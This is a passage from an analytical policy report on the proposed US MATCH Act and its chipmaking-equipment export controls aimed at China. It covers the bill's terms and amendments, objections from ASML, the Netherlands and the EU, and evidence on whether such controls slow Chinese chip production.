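3. After 150 days, they would either certify that every allied supplier country had done so or extend US controls to exports from those that had not. They could delay this once, by up to 90 days.

The bill's equipment list had to include all DUV immersion machines, so the NXT:1980i would have come under a countrywide ban. It also had to include certain specialised tools, such as those for etching at very low temperatures. Everything in class 3B993 would be added unless the agencies decided otherwise. The bill did not automatically include class 3B994 or every 300 mm tool, so its controls on new machines were narrower than those in the committee's plan.

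The bill was tougher on parts and servicing. It named Huawei and Hua Hong, covered SMIC, YMTC and CXMT by reference to an earlier law, and added all Chinese toolmakers. Their facilities could receive nothing subject to US export law, whereas the committee had proposed a list of particular components. The bill defined servicing to include remote help, software updates, training and maintenance advice. It set a policy of denying licences for servicing at the listed facilities and, read literally, for servicing listed equipment anywhere in China. On that reading, ASML could have lost the right to repair an immersion machine even in a Chinese fab that made only 28 nm chips. The main exception was for existing fabs owned by companies based outside the countries of concern.

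Baumgartner softened several terms before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) changed them as follows:

| Term | Original bill | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| First review of equipment and facilities | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
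| Exports to key facilities | policy of denial | presumption of denial |
| Servicing at key facilities | licence, with a policy of denial | licence, with a yearly certification that the presumption of denial applies |

Allies could therefore have up to 300 days to comply, compared with 240 in the original. The longer wait gives Chinese fabs more time to stockpile, a risk both versions mention in their conditions for an extension.

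In other respects the substitute is closer to the committee's plan. It names General Prohibition 10 as one way to require licences for servicing. It directs the agencies to consider controlling particular parts, including optics, lasers, DUV light sources and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place. It also lets companies submit information in confidence.

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the substitute by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50 (2026). It also advanced bills on a whistleblower programme, BIS hiring and BIS computer systems, so recommendations VII and VIII made progress too (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). The Senate companion bill (U.S. Congress) calls for allies to adopt the stricter policy of denial for exports to key facilities and for servicing there.

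In practice, the MATCH Act differs from the existing controls mainly in who can relax them. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* emphasises that the bill would write the controls into law. BIS could suspend the Affiliates Rule because it was a regulation, but could not suspend a statutory ban in the same way. The substitute would still leave the agencies considerable freedom to decide which equipment and fabs to list.

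### The 2027 defence act

The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export control measures, apparently the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. The House passed its version of the defence act on 22 July, according to *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2026), but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

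On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three export control bills, which needed only Scott's approval.

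The MATCH Act was still not law on 5 December 2026, when the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that Congress was still working to add it to the defence act before the holiday recess. 葉 gives the allies' deadline as 150 days, as in the original bill, rather than the 240 in Baumgartner's substitute. It was therefore unclear which deadline the final text would include and how strictly it would treat servicing.

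According to 葉, a senior European official told reporters that when the EU raised its concerns about the bill, the White House replied only that Congress was acting on its own initiative. If Congress includes the bill in the defence act, President Trump could block it only by vetoing the entire act.

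## Where toolmakers and allied governments disagree with the committee

Opposition to the committee's ideas became much more vocal once Congress began turning them into law. In 2025 the toolmakers mostly answered the report with technical points and assurances that they had followed the rules. By late 2026 ASML, the Dutch government and the EU were publicly opposing the MATCH Act. The Netherlands already restricts exports of ASML's better machines, so the dispute is mainly about how far the controls should go and who decides.

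### Replies to the report

The toolmakers' replies appear mainly in the endnotes, which include company statements about compliance and backlogged orders, and an objection from ASML. The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that ASML's best immersion machines could handle chips as small as 5 nm, and in some cases 3 nm. ASML answered that a fab would also need advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that the fab's yield (the share of chips that work) "would likely be economically unjustifiable".

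That is less reassuring if the buyer has state backing and wants the chips for strategic reasons. ASML's answer also supports the committee's case, because if lithography machines are not enough on their own, restricting etching and deposition tools would hold back advanced production too.

Tokyo Electron did not attack the report. Mark Dougherty, president of its US unit, told Reuters that he welcomed more coordination between the American and Japanese governments. The committee quotes its private letters to the Japanese and Dutch governments, in which it warned that controls lose their effect if allies take "a year or more" to update them. The report includes no reply from either government.

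The committee also had support outside Congress. Chris McGuire (2025), a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, testified at a House hearing that November. His testimony, *Protecting the Foundation*, argued that the existing controls had slowed China but still let it expand its chipmaking. He wanted countrywide controls on all equipment capable of advanced production, and he proposed suspending the exemption for allied countries until they matched American rules. In his view, servicing by companies in those countries helps advanced Chinese fabs keep their machines running and shifts business away from American companies.

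### Replies to the MATCH Act

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). He hoped American politicians would recognise after the midterm elections that the bill was a bad idea (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod*). But by early December, congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to include it in the defence act.

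The Dutch government objects most strongly to the threat of being forced to cooperate. In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said after talks in Washington that export controls work best "when countries cooperate out of conviction" (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). He said the bill concerned the core of the Dutch economy, and that such decisions were for the Dutch to make. In November he told parliament that the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). That is the worst case, since the bill would not automatically cover every machine for every Chinese fab.

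The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December. He argued that existing agreements were enough to address concerns about exporting advanced technology, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect.

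Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Several ministers raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own industrial interest because the ASML suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are German. Zeiss warned that the bill would burden European companies disproportionately and could disrupt chip supply chains.

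After the meeting, the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He added that Europe's controls worked and that there was "no leakage". His point about leakage does not address the committee's complaint, which is about legal sales. In a separate dispute over leakage, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in June that one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China, which ASML denied.

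China's government objected to American pressure on allies well before the MATCH Act. When the Dutch took over licensing of two immersion models in September 2024, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of coercing other countries to preserve its "global hegemony", Reuters reported. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a December commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, argued that the bill would use American domestic law to dictate sovereign states' policies. It predicted that Washington would alienate its allies while China built up its own industry.

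### Would a ban slow China's toolmakers or speed them up?

The committee argues that a ban could not make Beijing try much harder to build its own equipment industry, because that has been its goal since at least 2015. A state roadmap from that year called for Chinese DUV immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The government had started its main chip investment fund in 2014, and two later rounds brought the total to about $100 billion. Moolenaar told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

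But the 2015 plan set out the government's wishes, and fabs decide which machines to buy. A fab that can import a proven machine has little commercial reason to risk its production on an untested Chinese one. A ban would remove that choice and give Chinese toolmakers customers who have to work through the faults with them. This makes Dassen's prediction plausible, even though ASML has an interest in making it. The committee expects the opposite, because Chinese toolmakers would have fewer customers and get less engineering feedback if fewer fabs in China were busy.

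The committee is less convincing about money. It suggests that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much state capital as they can absorb, but it relies on a study from March 2021. It also warns that SiCarrier "recently raised" $2.8 billion and will use it to expand across the whole equipment market. If SiCarrier can use that much new capital, the industry has probably not reached its limit. According to the headline of the article the committee cites for the sum, SiCarrier was seeking the money.

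Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, and both sides can cite this growth. The committee can point out that it happened while Chinese fabs could still import most equipment. Its opponents can reply that fabs had reason to look for Chinese suppliers, because the United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 and introduced much broader controls in October 2022. Two data points are too few to show whether growth accelerated after either date, and both predate the larger package of US controls of December 2024.

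The committee has somewhat better evidence in lithography. China has never received an EUV machine, and by October 2025 it had not produced a commercially viable one. Blocking sales had therefore not quickly led to a Chinese substitute, although EUV machines are unusually hard to build. China also missed its 2025 target for immersion machines, but many of its fabs could still buy ASML's, so the missed target doesn't show how quickly China would have progressed without them.

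Chinese fabs still depend heavily on imported DUV machines. According to IO+, they bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. Zhang reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects the construction of Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

Critics of the servicing ban also warned in IO+ that Chinese chipmakers might take apart, modify and copy the machines they already have. Chipmakers could try this without a ban, but they have more reason to keep their machines intact if they can still get repairs. Even if they copied the design, they would need optics of a quality that China cannot yet make.

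After a ban, Chinese toolmakers' market share would rise towards 100% even if their machines were poor, because fabs could buy little else, so a rising share would not settle the argument. A better test would compare types of tool that faced countrywide controls with similar types that did not. ASML's argument would be stronger if Chinese versions of the controlled tools improved faster in yield, reliability and repeat orders. The evidence would support the committee if those tools improved no faster and their makers lost customers as fabs stopped expanding.

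### Would toolmakers make the lost sales elsewhere?

The committee says some toolmakers have acknowledged that they do not need China for long-term growth. Its main evidence is two remarks from autumn 2022. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were "absolutely" shut out of growth, "the fabs would be built somewhere else" and there "could be a temporary hiccup." He thought this would not greatly change ASML's outlook for 2030.

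Wennink's remark supports the committee, but he made it before sales to China boomed in 2023 and 2024. He was also talking about growth, whereas a countrywide ban could reduce ASML's existing business, including servicing if Washington restricted that too.

The committee quotes KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, answering a question about investment in Chinese fabs after the October 2022 controls. He said that "frankly, it doesn't matter that much" if customers choose not to invest there, because they will move the investment. The full remark, in note 45, is more cautious. Wallace began by saying that this was "not an area where we're going to provide much insight", then described customers trying to work out what the new rules meant for their plans in China.

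The full remark supports a narrower claim than the committee makes. Customers who can "move that investment" are presumably multinational chipmakers choosing between countries. A South Korean company can build its next memory fab at home instead of in China and buy the same inspection tools from KLA. SMIC or a fab owned by the city of Shenzhen cannot easily move its investment out of China. State-owned companies provided 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, so Wallace's reasoning does not apply to much of the business a ban would affect.

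The committee's other arguments create a further problem. If Chinese fabs make fewer chips, their customers will buy some from fabs elsewhere, and those fabs will need more equipment. But the committee also says that China is stockpiling machines and building capacity for political reasons. These purchases do not meet current demand for chips, so fabs in other countries would have no reason to buy the machines instead.

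ASML has considerable sales to lose in China. It earned €27 billion there over three years, according to NL Times, or about €9 billion a year. IO+ reports estimates that ASML's service revenue in China is $1 billion to $1.5 billion and that up to $9 billion of its sales there are at risk in total.

ASML can evidently grow while China becomes less important to it. It expected China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 36% of revenue in 2024. Yet Quell reports record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. This growth suggests that ASML could absorb a ban more easily in 2026 than in a weak market such as 2023, but the AI boom explains much of it, so it does not show that sales elsewhere replaced those lost in China.

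To settle the question, analysts would need to track orders for equipment that makes older types of chip, where Chinese capacity has grown most. If fabs outside China bought more of this equipment after new restrictions, the committee's argument would hold for that part of the market. Equipment orders for advanced AI fabs would provide little evidence, because chipmakers would probably have placed them anyway.

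### Have existing controls held back China's advanced chips?

The committee and McGuire agree that the controls have slowed China without stopping it. The committee reports that China's capacity for advanced logic chips has grown only a little since the United States listed SMIC in 2020. It also cites three estimates of how many Ascend AI chips Huawei would produce:

| Estimate | Published | 2025 | 2026 |
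|---|---|---|---|
| US government | June 2025 | at most 200,000 Ascend chips | none |
| Press report | February 2025 | 100,000 Ascend 910Cs and 300,000 weaker 910Bs | none |
| Outside analysis | September 2025 | 800,000 Ascend 910Cs | about 300,000, if high-bandwidth memory stays scarce |

The committee presents the government and press figures as similar, but only after converting the press figures into 250,000 "equivalent" 910Cs, on the basis that a 910B is half as powerful as a 910C. Counted as individual chips, the press figures total 400,000, twice the government's maximum. It is unclear whether the government made a similar conversion.

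The 2026 figure was a forecast from September 2025, so it cannot show what Huawei made. It would be a fall of more than 60% from the outside analysts' own figure for 2025, but a rise of at least 50% from the government's figure for that year.

Even the highest estimate is less than 6% of the number of AI chips that American companies were expected to deploy at home in 2025. Many of those chips are also more powerful. The committee says Nvidia's Blackwell chips have two, three or four times the performance of a 910C, depending on the model. The first two figures are sound, but the fourfold figure appears to rely on an improvement in less precise 4-bit calculations, whereas the committee measured the 910C in 16-bit ones.

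But equipment controls are not necessarily the cause of low output. The committee attributes the high estimate for 2025 to a stockpile linked to a chip foundry's possible breach of export rules, so Huawei's output that year may be a poor measure of what Chinese fabs could produce themselves. The forecast decline in 2026 depends on a shortage of memory. Equipment controls may contribute to that shortage by making it harder for CXMT to expand, but restrictions on selling the memory itself also contribute.

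The Dutch and the committee also draw different conclusions from the same slow growth. Jetten considers existing agreements sufficient, while the committee sees Huawei's chips as evidence of what fabs can still do with DUV machines. According to IO+, Chinese engineers compensate for the older equipment by exposing each wafer several times, which costs more and produces fewer good chips.

Production data for 2026 would help more than another forecast. The important figures are how many advanced wafers SMIC processes, how many of its chips work and how much high-bandwidth memory CXMT makes. Engineers could also take Ascend chips apart to identify which parts came from older foreign stock. If Chinese factories quickly increased output using machines bought under the current rules, the case for broader controls would be stronger.

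### May Washington compel its allies?

The Dutch object on the principle that each country sets its own export rules. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). This objection would stand even if the Dutch agreed that China should not have a particular machine. Sjoerdsma also makes the practical argument that coercion makes voluntary cooperation harder. American officials need that cooperation because Dutch authorities license ASML's exports and are better placed to monitor them.

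The committee prefers diplomacy but argues that Washington cannot wait indefinitely for other governments. While they hesitate, Chinese fabs buy more machines, and American companies lose orders to competitors. The committee wants toolmakers from every allied country to bear the short-term pain equally. The US government had already made a similar complaint. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department undersecretary responsible for export controls, accused other countries of "backfilling", or supplying what American companies could not. He threatened unilateral action, according to van Gerven (2025), in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*.

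The fairness argument works better against Japan than against the Netherlands, because TEL competes directly with American companies while ASML has no American rival in lithography. If the Netherlands banned all of ASML's sales to China, Applied and Lam would gain few orders. The committee's case for restricting ASML therefore has to rest on security.

American policy on chip sales weakens the committee's case with the Dutch. Critics cited by IO+ note that Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The committee's leaders can answer that they oppose such sales too, but allied governments have to deal with American policy as a whole.

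Experience suggests that pressure can work. The Dutch government took over licensing of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i eleven months after the United States restricted them unilaterally. McGuire also argues that American extraterritorial controls have proved effective. But the Dutch could accept that change partly because it returned decisions about Dutch machines to The Hague. The MATCH Act would take those decisions away from The Hague if the Dutch missed the deadline.

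ASML could also face conflicting laws. In April 2026 China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign extraterritorial rules it considers unlawful, according to People's Daily. IO+ reports that foreign companies could also face heavy penalties under new Chinese decrees if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML had a contract to maintain a machine in Shanghai and American law forbade the repair, it might have to break one country's law or the other's. Beijing might also restrict exports of critical raw materials. The committee does not estimate what such retaliation would cost.

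A Dutch ban on Dutch exports might expose ASML to less legal risk, because it would not be extraterritorial. This gives Washington another reason to prefer an agreement, although China also complained when the Dutch tightened their own rules in 2024.

Europe has begun to organise a common response. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said alongside Jetten that Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*). Jetten planned to raise the bill with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami.

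Evidence cannot settle whether one ally has the right to make another's export policy, but it can help show whether compulsion works. If Congress passes the bill, the relevant evidence will include whether the Netherlands and Japan adopt matching controls before the deadline, whether they share less information with American officials afterwards, and whether Beijing actually penalises companies that comply.
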